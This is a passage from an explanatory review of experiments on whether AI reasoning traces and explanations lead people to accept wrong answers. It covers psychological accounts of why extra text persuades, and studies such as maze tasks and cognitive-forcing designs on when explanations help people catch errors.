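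People may also misjudge how the sentences in a trace influence one another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), researchers determined which sentences in a trace had influenced later ones and asked people to identify them. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who sees an early error in a trace and concludes that it must have affected the answer is making this kind of judgment.

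A reader can still use the trace to check an answer, since they can check whether a calculation is correct without knowing how the model used it. The people in Palod and colleagues' experiment mostly couldn't do this, because the problems were too hard for them.

### Traces on problems that readers could partly solve

Fernandes and colleagues used problems that their participants were better able to solve. In their preregistered experiment, 559 participants each answered ten LSAT-style logic questions, chosen so that the AI got five right. Participants pasted each question into a chat window, read the AI's response and then chose their own answer. The answer-only group saw only the AI's answer, and the summary group saw GPT-5's own reasoning summary with the answer. The full-trace group saw a complete trace and then had to press a button to see the answer.

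| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw the full reasoning trace answered 0.72 fewer questions correctly than those who saw only the answer, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The summary made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted that both would improve scores. Both kinds of reasoning raised trust by about 0.2 points. People in every group overestimated their scores, by 1.7 questions with the answer only, 2.0 with a summary and 2.4 with the full trace. People in all three groups thought they had done about equally well, so the extra overestimation with the trace came entirely from their lower scores.

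Fernandes and colleagues don't report how often people accepted wrong answers, and the scores reveal less about this than they might seem to. If h is the share of questions that a person answers correctly when the AI is right, and g is the share they answer correctly when it is wrong, then their score is

5h + 5g.

The value h is the right-answer acceptance rate, because a person who correctly answers a question the AI got right has chosen the AI's answer. A summary could therefore have raised h and lowered g by the same amount, increasing overreliance without changing the score, as the highlighted words did for beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The rise in trust makes it reasonable to suspect this happened, but doesn't show that it did.

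The formula does set an upper limit on overreliance. Since h can't exceed 1, people with only the answer must have got at least 24% of the questions right when the AI was wrong, so they accepted at most 76% of its wrong answers. With the full trace, the limit is 91%. The true rates could be much lower. If both groups accepted right answers equally often, the drop in score would mean that the trace lowered people's accuracy by 14 points on the questions the AI got wrong, probably mostly because they accepted more of its answers. But people with the trace could also have rejected more right answers, for example because it confused them.

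Participants' comments give some support to the first possibility. About 35% of those shown the full trace described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those shown a summary. In the full-trace group, 21% said they worked out an answer before comparing it with the AI's, versus 29% of the summary group. But about 10% of the full-trace group complained that the traces were too long or confusing, and some asked the AI to shorten them.

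There are also several reasons why the trace itself may not have caused the lower scores:

- The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its own. Both models scored five out of ten on the chosen questions, but they may have explained themselves differently.
- Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the AI's answer. The researchers expected this to encourage people to think for themselves, in which case it would have hidden some of the harm from the trace. But people who didn't press it, or who had already settled on an answer from a misreading of the trace, might have done worse for that reason.
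- The models wrote their responses during the experiment, and participants could ask follow-up questions. The AI may therefore not have given every participant the same answers, and the smaller model may have been less consistent than GPT-5.

Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems and consider the comparison between the summary and the bare answer the cleanest, because GPT-5 produced both. In that comparison, which is the better guide to products that show summaries, trust was higher with the summary but performance was no better.

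### Why traces might help some readers and hurt others

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people made slightly better judgments with raw traces than with no explanation (60.5% correct against 53.1%), but in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people performed worse with raw traces. Chance or differences between the experiments could explain this, or traces may help people who have no other basis for judging an answer but hinder people who could have found the answer themselves.

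Palod and colleagues collected familiarity ratings, which allow a small test of this idea. The table shows how often people at each level of familiarity correctly judged whether the AI's answer was right.

| Familiarity with the problem | Nothing | Raw trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
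| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did much worse with a raw trace than with no explanation, but about equally well with a summary. Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern. People who didn't know the answer did better with a trace. Two-sided explanations showed the same pattern as traces, which makes sense if their objections make people doubt what they already know.

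The results on LSAT-style questions fit this account too. People who saw only the AI's answer scored higher than the AI did, so they must have solved some of the questions it got wrong, using knowledge that a misleading trace could undermine. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that seeing the AI's reasoning led people to make less use of a rating that the AI didn't have.

The evidence for this is thin. Palod and colleagues don't report how many judgments each figure in the familiarity table is based on, or test whether the differences are significant. Few participants can have known the answers to such hard problems, so the top row probably comes from very few judgments. The 63.6% could come from as few as 11 judgments, 7 of them correct. In that case, two more correct judgments would have raised it to 82%, above the figure for people who saw no explanation.

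## Why might extra text or detail persuade?

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an AI's answer even when it is wrong, but few of the experiments that measured this effect tested what causes it. Psychology research suggests at least five possible reasons. People may take length as a sign of quality, or go along with anything that has the form of a reason. They may find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, or mistake ease of reading for understanding. They may also treat good reasons as evidence, which good reasons often are. Most of the original experiments were done decades before chatbots and involved people persuading other people, so several of these ideas apply to AI explanations only by analogy.

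### Length as a sign of quality

People can see how long an argument is even if they don't want to evaluate it. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish systematic processing, in which people evaluate the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they use rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right". If "more arguments means a better case" is one of those rules, extra arguments should sway people with little at stake, since they have the least reason to read closely.

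An early experiment found something closer to the opposite. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had 183 students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for an unpopular position, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. The administrator gave either two or six arguments, and had either praised or insulted undergraduates earlier in the interview. Some students expected to discuss the same topic later, which gave them a reason to form a sound opinion, while the others expected to discuss a different topic.

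The extra arguments had a clear effect only on the students who expected to discuss the topic. On a 15-point scale, their opinions shifted by about 3.0 points after six arguments and 1.3 after two. The other students shifted by about 2.3 points after six arguments and 1.5 after two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students responded to the administrator's manner instead, shifting by 2.6 points when he was likable and 1.2 when he wasn't.

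Chaiken had predicted this because she assumed that arguments persuade only people who read them. The students who expected a discussion spent longer on the text and remembered more of its arguments. But the evidence that the two groups responded differently to extra arguments is weak (p = 0.24), so the extra arguments may have had similar effects on both groups.

Petty and Cacioppo found support for the rule of thumb four years later, in 1984. According to Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, people who seemed to be using rules of thumb agreed more with messages containing nine arguments than with messages containing three. Wood and colleagues expect argument quality to matter little to such readers, because judging it takes careful reading. Chaiken later listed message length and number of arguments among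 the surface cues that people use in place of careful reading, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) also list the number of arguments.

Extra arguments can persuade careful readers because of what they contain, and casual readers because there are many of them. If casual readers respond to quantity, padding an AI explanation would make them more likely to accept its answer, and it would work as well for wrong answers as for right ones. If readers respond to the content, padding would have no effect. The experiments on the length of AI explanations changed quantity and content together, so they can't show which one readers responded to.

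*Adjust for Trust* (2025), one of the few works on AI advice to address long explanations directly, summarises earlier research as showing that people who receive long text explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. This describes heuristic processing well, but it doesn't show that the same people would have checked a shorter text more carefully.

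### A reason with nothing in it

People may also respond to the form of a reason. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) report an experiment at a university library's copying machine. When someone was about to use it, an experimenter asked to go first and either gave no reason, said "because I'm in a rush", or said "because I have to make copies", which tells the listener nothing new. The request counted as a small favour if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and a big one if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many of the 120 people agreed.

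| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script of agreeing when a favour came with a reason, without taking in what the reason was. For a big favour, people seemed to pay attention, and the empty reason had no effect.

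The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that these data are too noisy to support any such conclusion. Each percentage for small favours comes from 15 or 16 people. For those favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 points, with a standard error of 14. Over both kinds of favour together, it raised agreement by 12.5 points, from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11. Langer and colleagues did predict the pattern in advance, which strengthens their case, but a study this small could produce a significant result only if the estimated effect was very large.

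*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports a series of similar experiments that cast doubt on the finding. In one, fewer people agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so people were listening to the reason. Two others, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, though Folkes used different wording, so these were not exact repeats. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

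Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

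None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten in each of the other two groups did. Two of the ten people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Because the groups were so small, the researchers didn't run statistical tests. Pooling the two groups with explanations gives eight of 20 people choosing the salad, compared with none of the ten without explanations. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if explanations had no effect.

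The empty explanations in this study still had some content, though. One told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason given is worthless, but the first part is a claim that the salad would work best, and people without explanations apparently never saw it. All four people who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim rather than to the mere presence of a reason. The salad also wasn't a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether empty reasons lead people to accept mistakes.

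*My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which an AI predicted whether songs would do well in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some people also saw "bogus" explanations, meaning plausible ones that don't reflect how the AI made its prediction. Those people were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. This shows that adding a plausible reason doesn't always persuade people. It doesn't directly contradict the idea that empty reasons work, because bogus explanations have content that people can disagree with.

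If people responded only to the presence of a reason, they would accept AI answers more often once any reason was given, and a longer or better explanation would make no further difference. An experiment on chatbots could test this with an empty explanation, such as "the answer is B because B is the option that fits the question best". Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies might use empty explanations as a baseline, because a comparison with no explanation can't show whether people are responding to the content.

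### A detailed story

Some of the best-known research on why detail convinces people tests the conjunction rule, which says that A and B can't be more likely to both be true than B is to be true, because B is true whenever both are. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman named Linda as outspoken, bright and, as a student, deeply concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, even though it can't be more likely than the first.

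Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They attribute it to people judging how well a description fits instead of how likely it is. The added detail makes the statement fit Linda better. When students could bet on one of the statements to win $10, 56% still chose the wrong one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated how likely each statement was.

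Details are especially persuasive when they supply a cause. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Their typical estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their typical estimate was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. In another problem, people thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee.

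Whether the details are connected also matters. When students compared the chance that a man had had a heart attack with the chance that he had had one and was over 55, 58% wrongly judged the second more likely. When the second statement combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, 29% did.

An AI explanation also offers a set of connected claims that lead to a conclusion, so it is tempting to say that people who find a longer explanation more convincing commit the conjunction fallacy. Usually they don't. Suppose an explanation consists of steps S₁ to Sₙ and an answer A. The explanation is entirely right only if every step and the answer are right, so

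P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ and A) ≤ P(Sᵢ) for every step i, and ≤ P(A).

Adding a step to an explanation cannot make the whole explanation more likely to be right. If the new step follows with certainty from the earlier ones, the probability stays the same, so a 50-step mathematical proof can be as certain as its assumptions.

The answer can be right even if a step is wrong, however. For example, someone might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. That isn't a valid step, but it gives the correct answer of 1/4. The probability of the answer is therefore

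P(A) = P(steps all right) × P(A if they are) + P(some step wrong) × P(A if one is).

If each step in an eight-step explanation has a 95% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If the answer is always right when all the steps are, and right 40% of the time otherwise, it has about an 80% chance of being right. So a reader can reasonably be 80% sure of the answer but only 66% sure of the explanation.

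Reading the steps also gives people new information. Someone might think an answer has a 50% chance of being right, then raise that to 95% after reading a sound derivation, which is strong evidence for the answer. This doesn't violate the conjunction rule, because the rule compares two claims given the same information.

The table uses the example of the coat that starts at £50, goes up by 20% and then comes down by 20% to show when a reader breaks the rule.

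| What the reader thinks | Conjunction fallacy? |
|---|---|
| "The coat went up to £60, then down by £12, and now costs £48" is more likely than "the coat now costs £48" | Yes |
| "The whole explanation is right" is more likely than "step 3 is right" | Yes |
| "The coat now costs £48" is more likely than it seemed before reading the steps | No |
| "The coat now costs £48" is more likely than "every step is right" | No |
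| Each of eight steps is 95% likely, so the whole explanation is 95% likely | No, but the estimate is too high unless the steps are all right or wrong together |

In each "yes" case, the reader has to hold both beliefs at the same time, on the same information. Tversky and Kahneman use a separate term, conjunction error, for cases like the forecasters', in which one group rates a claim and another group rates the same claim with a detail added. Experiments that compare an AI's answer alone with its answer plus reasons are neither kind of case, because both groups judge the same claim, that the answer is right, and one group has more information.

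A looser idea carries over, namely that describing a plausible way for something to be true makes it seem more likely. To be consistent, forecasters who gave an invasion and a suspension together a 0.47% chance would have had to give the suspension alone at least that much. Mentioning the invasion seems to have more than tripled their estimate, although nobody had told them an invasion was coming. Some of that increase may have been reasonable, since the question may have reminded them of a possibility they had overlooked. An AI's explanation can do the same for an answer. But the explanation is no reason to prefer that answer if the AI could have described an equally plausible way for a different answer to be right.

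*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites Koehler's finding that simply presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true, which fits the idea that extra text persuades. But it also cites Lombrozo's finding that people prefer explanations with a single clause to ones with several, even when the longer explanation is more probable. So people don't always find more detail more convincing.

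Researchers also disagree about what causes the conjunction fallacy. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes it to random noise in people's judgments, and notes that people make the mistake even about imaginary aliens, for whom they have no stereotype to match. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes theories in which people choose the option that the evidence supports most, instead of the most probable one. Linda's description supports her being a feminist bank teller more than her being a bank teller. If people judge this way, a good explanation might persuade them because the answer and the reasons support each other, whether or not either is true. If random noise causes the mistake, we have less reason to expect detail in an AI's explanation to make it more persuasive.

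No published experiment appears to have tested whether people commit the conjunction fallacy when reading an LLM's reasoning. The closest work concerns "if–then" rules that a program has learned from data. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) examines how the number of conditions in a rule affects how plausible people find it, and *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) considers whether the fallacy affects how people interpret these rules. Unlike the conditions in a rule, each step in a chain of reasoning is supposed to support the next.

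### Text that is easy to read

People may also mistake the ease of reading something, which psychologists call fluency, for a sign that they understand it or that it is true. In an experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were more likely to call a statement true when its colour made it easy to read against the background. LLMs write smoothly whether or not they are right, so fluency could make their wrong answers more convincing.

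In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre reported that people reason more carefully when a task feels difficult, which would imply that smooth text makes them careless. The evidence for this related idea is poor, and Aether Mug's *Famous Cognitive Psychology Experiments that Failed to Replicate*, a list on a personal website, includes the study. Easy text could still seem truer even if difficulty doesn't make people more careful.

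On this account, a clear explanation should persuade more people than a clumsy one with the same content and length, even when the answer is wrong. The account doesn't clearly predict that longer explanations are more persuasive, since extra text takes more effort to read. A numbered list might make an explanation more persuasive, because people find lists easy to follow.

None of the experiments on AI explanations has varied ease of reading while keeping the content the same. The best indirect evidence comes from Palod and colleagues, whose participants accepted far more wrong answers when they said, after judging the answer, that a reasoning trace had helped them. People found the raw traces least helpful, but the traces led them to accept as many right answers as the much tidier one-sided explanations did, so readability can't be the only thing that matters.

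An explanation can also seem more convincing because it matches what people expect. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) calls this plausibility and cites studies in which plausible advice from people and from machines led users to trust incorrect information, especially when they knew little about the subject. Plausibility differs from fluency because it depends on the reader's beliefs rather than on the writing, so a badly written explanation can still be plausible.

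### Reasons as evidence

Being persuaded by an explanation can also be reasonable, unlike the mistakes suggested so far, because the explanation can be good evidence that the answer is right. How much more willing a sensible reader should be to accept the answer depends on how often convincing explanations accompany right answers and how often they accompany wrong ones.

Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones come with convincing explanations. An answer with a convincing explanation therefore has a 54 in 78, or 69%, chance of being right. If the AI explained its wrong answers convincingly just as often as its right ones, that chance would stay at 60%, and a convincing explanation would be no evidence that the answer is right.

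A sensible reader in this example can end up accepting many more wrong answers. Suppose they accept an answer only if it has at least a 65% chance of being right. Without explanations, they would reject everything and judge 40% of answers correctly. With explanations, they would accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and judge 70% of answers correctly. The explanations help overall even though they raise acceptance of wrong answers from zero to 60%, so a rise in that rate doesn't show that people are being irrational.

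In two studies, though, explanations weren't clearly more persuasive for right answers than for wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. The study couldn't detect a difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice, so the apparent modest benefit is uncertain. Among Khanna and colleagues' medical students, the AI's reasoning moved people about as far towards wrong diagnoses as towards right ones. If the reasoning had been useful evidence to them, it should have moved them further towards the right ones.

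If longer explanations go with right answers more often, people should likewise have more confidence in answers with longer explanations. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, length didn't indicate whether an answer was right, because the researchers chose the length of each explanation. Participants didn't know this and may have been using a rule that works elsewhere. For example, when people gave each other financial advice, they explained their right answers more richly than their wrong ones.

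Whether the rule works for AI depends on the model. A reasoning model might write more when a problem is hard for it, so a long trace would suggest that the answer is more likely to be wrong. A reader would need experience of the model's answers, with feedback on which were right, to learn whether its longer responses are more or less likely to be correct.

### Which findings each idea explains

The table compares the five ideas with four findings from experiments on AI explanations.

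| Idea | One reason raised agreement, but three raised it little further (Chen and colleagues) | Confidence rose from short to long explanations (Steyvers and colleagues) | Reasoning moved people as far towards wrong answers as right ones (Khanna and colleagues) | People accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations contradicted themselves (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length as a sign of quality | Only if one paragraph already looks long enough | Yes | Yes | No |
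| The form of a reason | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A detailed story | Yes, if the first reason supplies the story | Yes | Yes, if wrong answers come with equally good stories | Yes |
| Easy reading | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if contradictions interrupt the reading |
| Reasons as evidence | Yes, if the reasons aren't independent | Yes, if people expect length to go with right answers | Only if people can't tell good reasons from bad | Yes |

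The form of a reason most directly explains why agreement jumps with the first reason and then levels off, but people who weigh the content could respond the same way. In the example of the AI that is right 60% of the time, one convincing reason raised the chance that the answer was right to 69%. If each further reason were independent evidence of the same strength, a second would raise it to 77% and a third to 84%. But an AI that can give one convincing reason for an answer can probably give two more, whether or not the answer is right. In that case the chance stays at 69%, and a sensible reader would be no more convinced by three reasons than by one.

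Contradictions put people off, so they must be reading at least some of the text, not just responding to its length or form. They may treat reasons as evidence, but that alone doesn't explain why good and bad reasoning persuaded the medical students equally. The findings seem to fit best with the idea that people treat a coherent reason as evidence but don't allow for how easily an LLM can produce one for a wrong answer. This is a guess, and it fits partly because it is flexible. The idea that detailed stories persuade people fits for the same reason, and nobody has tested it directly on AI explanations.

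If the guess is right, people who have seen an AI argue convincingly for wrong answers should be harder to persuade. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found a hint of this. When the AI was wrong and gave a text explanation, it misled people with no AI experience 73.3% of the time and people with experience 36.9% of the time. The gap was much smaller, 40.2% against 32.3%, when averaged over all the study's kinds of explanation, including charts and highlighted words. The researchers didn't choose who had experience, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as education or interest in the task.

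## When does more explanation help people reject wrong answers?

An explanation can help people catch errors if it gives them a test that is easier than working out the answer. Checking by hand whether 8,051 is prime can take 23 divisions. If an AI answers that it isn't prime because 83 × 97 = 8,051, the reader can confirm this with one multiplication. If the AI gives the same two factors for 8,053, which is prime, the reader can see the error from the last digits, because 3 × 7 ends in 1, not 3.

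The added text helps here because it reduces the time and effort a person needs to check an answer using its explanation. Explanations in the chatbot experiments often did little to reduce that effort. For example, a reader who doesn't know when Paris hosted the Olympics can't confirm a list of dates without looking them up. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is partly why earlier studies didn't find that explanations reduced overreliance. They ran five experiments, with 731 people in total, on a task where checking can take very little effort.

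### Weighing the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow from behavioural economics the idea that people put in mental effort when they expect it to be worthwhile. Someone who has an AI's answer can accept it, which takes no effort but will sometimes be a mistake. They can also do the task themselves or use the explanation to check the answer. The researchers argue that people weigh these options, mostly without noticing, and overrely on the AI when accepting its answer seems best.

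The researchers put this in words, but a simple version in symbols makes the predictions easier to see. Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, and b the value to the person of getting a question right. Someone who accepts everything loses b on a share e of the questions, so a reliable way to avoid those mistakes is worth eb per question. Let T be the cost of doing the task alone and V the cost of checking the answer with the explanation, in the same units. If T is below eb, people will do the task themselves and catch errors without any explanation. If T and V are both above eb, they will accept whatever the AI suggests. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only when

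V < eb < T.

For example, suppose that an AI is wrong a quarter of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, so that eb is 12.5 cents. If doing the task takes effort worth 30 cents and checking the explanation takes effort worth 5 cents, people will accept wrong answers without the explanation and catch them with it. If a right answer earns only one cent, eb is a quarter of a cent, and they will accept wrong answers either way. (Most people also like being right, so b is never only money.)

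### Five experiments with mazes

In the experiments, people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved without help in pilot tests. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Participants first practised with the AI and learned after each maze whether they had been right, but they received no feedback during the test.

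The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. The table compares the odds that people accepted a wrong exit, meaning the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it. The ratios come from converting the researchers' coefficients, assuming these are differences in log-odds. The coefficients almost certainly aren't percentage points, because one has an interval reaching 154.

| Comparison | Maze | Ratio of the odds of accepting a wrong exit (95% interval) |
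|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, relative to highlighted path | Easy | 1.2 (0.2–8.8) |
| Suggestion only, relative to highlighted path | Medium | 2.5 (0.7–8.0) |
| Suggestion only, relative to highlighted path | Hard | 5.7 (2.4–15.8) |
| Written directions, relative to highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 (1.7–16) |
| Written directions, relative to highlighted path | Hard | 5.1 (2.0–13) |
| 1 cent per right answer, relative to 50 cents | Hard | 2.5 (1.5–4.3) |

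On hard mazes, highlights clearly reduced overreliance, with an odds ratio of 5.7. If someone had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong exit without highlights, that ratio would lower the chance to about 15%. People with highlights were also more accurate overall on hard mazes, so they weren't just rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong. The fourth experiment found the effect again in a new group, with a larger odds ratio (11.8).

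The evidence that highlights help more as mazes get harder is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues found a clear effect on hard mazes and no clear effect on easy or medium ones. Their model predicts no effect on easy mazes. But the intervals for easy and medium mazes are wide enough to include the estimate for hard mazes, and the effects on hard and easy mazes differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. People rarely needed help on the easy mazes, so highlights had few accepted errors to prevent.

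The written directions are more relevant to chatbots. A group of 170 people received the AI's route in words, such as "left, left, up, right, down". Like the highlights, the directions described the whole route, but readers had to trace it onto the maze themselves. They were no better or worse at rejecting wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. The long text therefore didn't seem to persuade anyone, perhaps because a list of directions doesn't read like an argument.

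The researchers also tested how far overreliance could fall. In an exploratory experiment, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong exit. Each person seems to have seen three wrong exits, and zero out of 45 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 7%. The experiment shows that people reject answers they know to be wrong. Its bigger limitation is that it doesn't provide a way to make errors this obvious in practice, because anyone who can colour the mistake blue has already found it and could correct the answer instead.

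In a test of the effect of pay, 114 people did half of their hard mazes for one cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the pay was higher, with or without highlights. Because everyone worked at both rates, the contrast may have made the lower one feel especially unrewarding, so a flat pay rise might have a smaller effect.

Finally, the researchers had 76 people choose between doing mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing them with an explanation for fewer credits. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. They gave up the most credits for the explanations that also reduced overreliance most, which fits the model.

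### Where the maze result may not carry over

In these mazes, only a path that breaks a rule can reach a wrong exit, and the walls are visible on the screen. Most questions people ask chatbots aren't like this. The wrong answer about Paris and Tokyo, for example, came with four correct dates, so a reader who looked them all up might become more confident in it. The check must therefore be both easy to do and likely to fail when the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations that real AI systems don't provide.

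The simple version of the model above also implies that adding an explanation can only lower overreliance or leave it unchanged, but Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points. The model could allow for this if people decide whether to check based on ê, how likely they think an error is. They would then check when the cost of checking is below êb, and a convincing explanation would lower both ê and that cost. For example, if b is 50 cents and an explanation lowers ê from 25% to 10%, the value of checking falls from 12.5 cents to 5. People would then be less likely to check, even if the explanation also cut the cost of checking from 10 cents to 7.

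Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations because sorting reviews was too easy to need help and the explanations for the law-school questions were too hard to use. Both reasons are plausible, but one or the other would fit almost any failure to find a benefit. To test the model, researchers need to measure the effort of checking before they know the result. Reading time is not an adequate measure. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanations took less than half as long to read as Wikipedia passages, but people who read them caught fewer of ChatGPT's mistakes.

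### Part of an explanation, or all of it

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments in which full explanations led to less overreliance than partial ones, the opposite of what we would expect if length itself made people accept wrong answers. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. In both, the AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, part of one, or none.

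People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full one. The researchers had hoped that leaving people to work out the rest of a partial explanation would make them think harder. This may have happened, but not enough to make up for the help that was left out.

These tasks resemble the mazes more than the chatbot questions. Someone looking for the shortest path can add up the lengths on the screen, and many people can recognise a misspelled word once something draws their attention to it. Extra explanation can help people check the answer in such tasks. The result counts against the idea that more explanation always increases overreliance, but it doesn't show that a longer argument about history or medicine would help.

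A partial explanation also differs from the reasoning with missing steps in Park and colleagues' experiment. Their participants weren't warned that anything was missing and mostly didn't notice. The partial explanations were meant to get people to fill the gap. Telling chatbot users which steps an explanation leaves out might have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Making people stop and think

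Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, all with explanations, in an experiment with 199 people. Together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with two simpler ways of showing an explanation. In the maze model, they work by making it take more effort to accept an answer without thinking, rather than by making the answer easier to check.

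However, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing designs also made people accept fewer of the AI's right answers. That looks more like general caution than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose designs by user preference would probably drop the most effective ones. Users might also learn to click past the obstacles over time, and de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested such strategies within single sessions.

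How much explanations help people may depend on their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". People who scored high benefited more from the forcing designs, and more from explanations in the experiments with paths and grammar. On hard mazes, need for cognition made no clear difference to how much highlights helped. On medium mazes, an unplanned analysis found that high scorers gained less from highlights, possibly because people who enjoy mazes solve them anyway. In an experiment on loan approvals, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between high and low scorers. These results are too mixed for need for cognition to reliably predict who will be misled by a bad explanation.

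Cau's experiment also suggests that an explanation can be useful even if it is hard to understand. People were more accurate when the explanation described what would have to be different for the AI to change its decision, but not when it listed the details behind the decision. They found the first kind harder to understand. It also led them to rely more on the AI when it was right, so the gain may have come from accepting more right answers rather than rejecting more wrong ones.

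### Expertise and pay only help if people can check

Knowing a subject should make it easier both to do a task and to check an answer. An explanation should therefore help most when readers can follow a check but couldn't easily have solved the problem themselves. Readers who already know the answer don't need the explanation, and those who can't follow it can't use it to check the answer.

An experiment with medical students by Khanna and colleagues shows why this may not be enough. Explanations of wrong diagnoses hurt the best students' performance more than the weakest students'. If the symptoms the AI cited were really in the case notes, a student who checked each one would have found nothing wrong. The error would have been in how the AI weighed the symptoms, and checking that is close to making the diagnosis oneself. Expertise would then protect people only if they had a reason to redo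 the whole task.

Paying people more to check answers, or warning them about the stakes, will also probably do little when they lack the means to check. In the maze experiment with bonuses, the AI seems to have been wrong on four of the 16 mazes, so avoiding its mistakes was worth 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate. Avoiding mistakes was worth the same amount per problem in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, where the AI was wrong half the time and a correct judgment earned 25 cents. Yet people there accepted about 54% of wrong answers, with or without a reasoning trace, likely because they couldn't check solutions to very hard exam problems at any reasonable rate of pay.

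### Tools for checking a long reasoning trace

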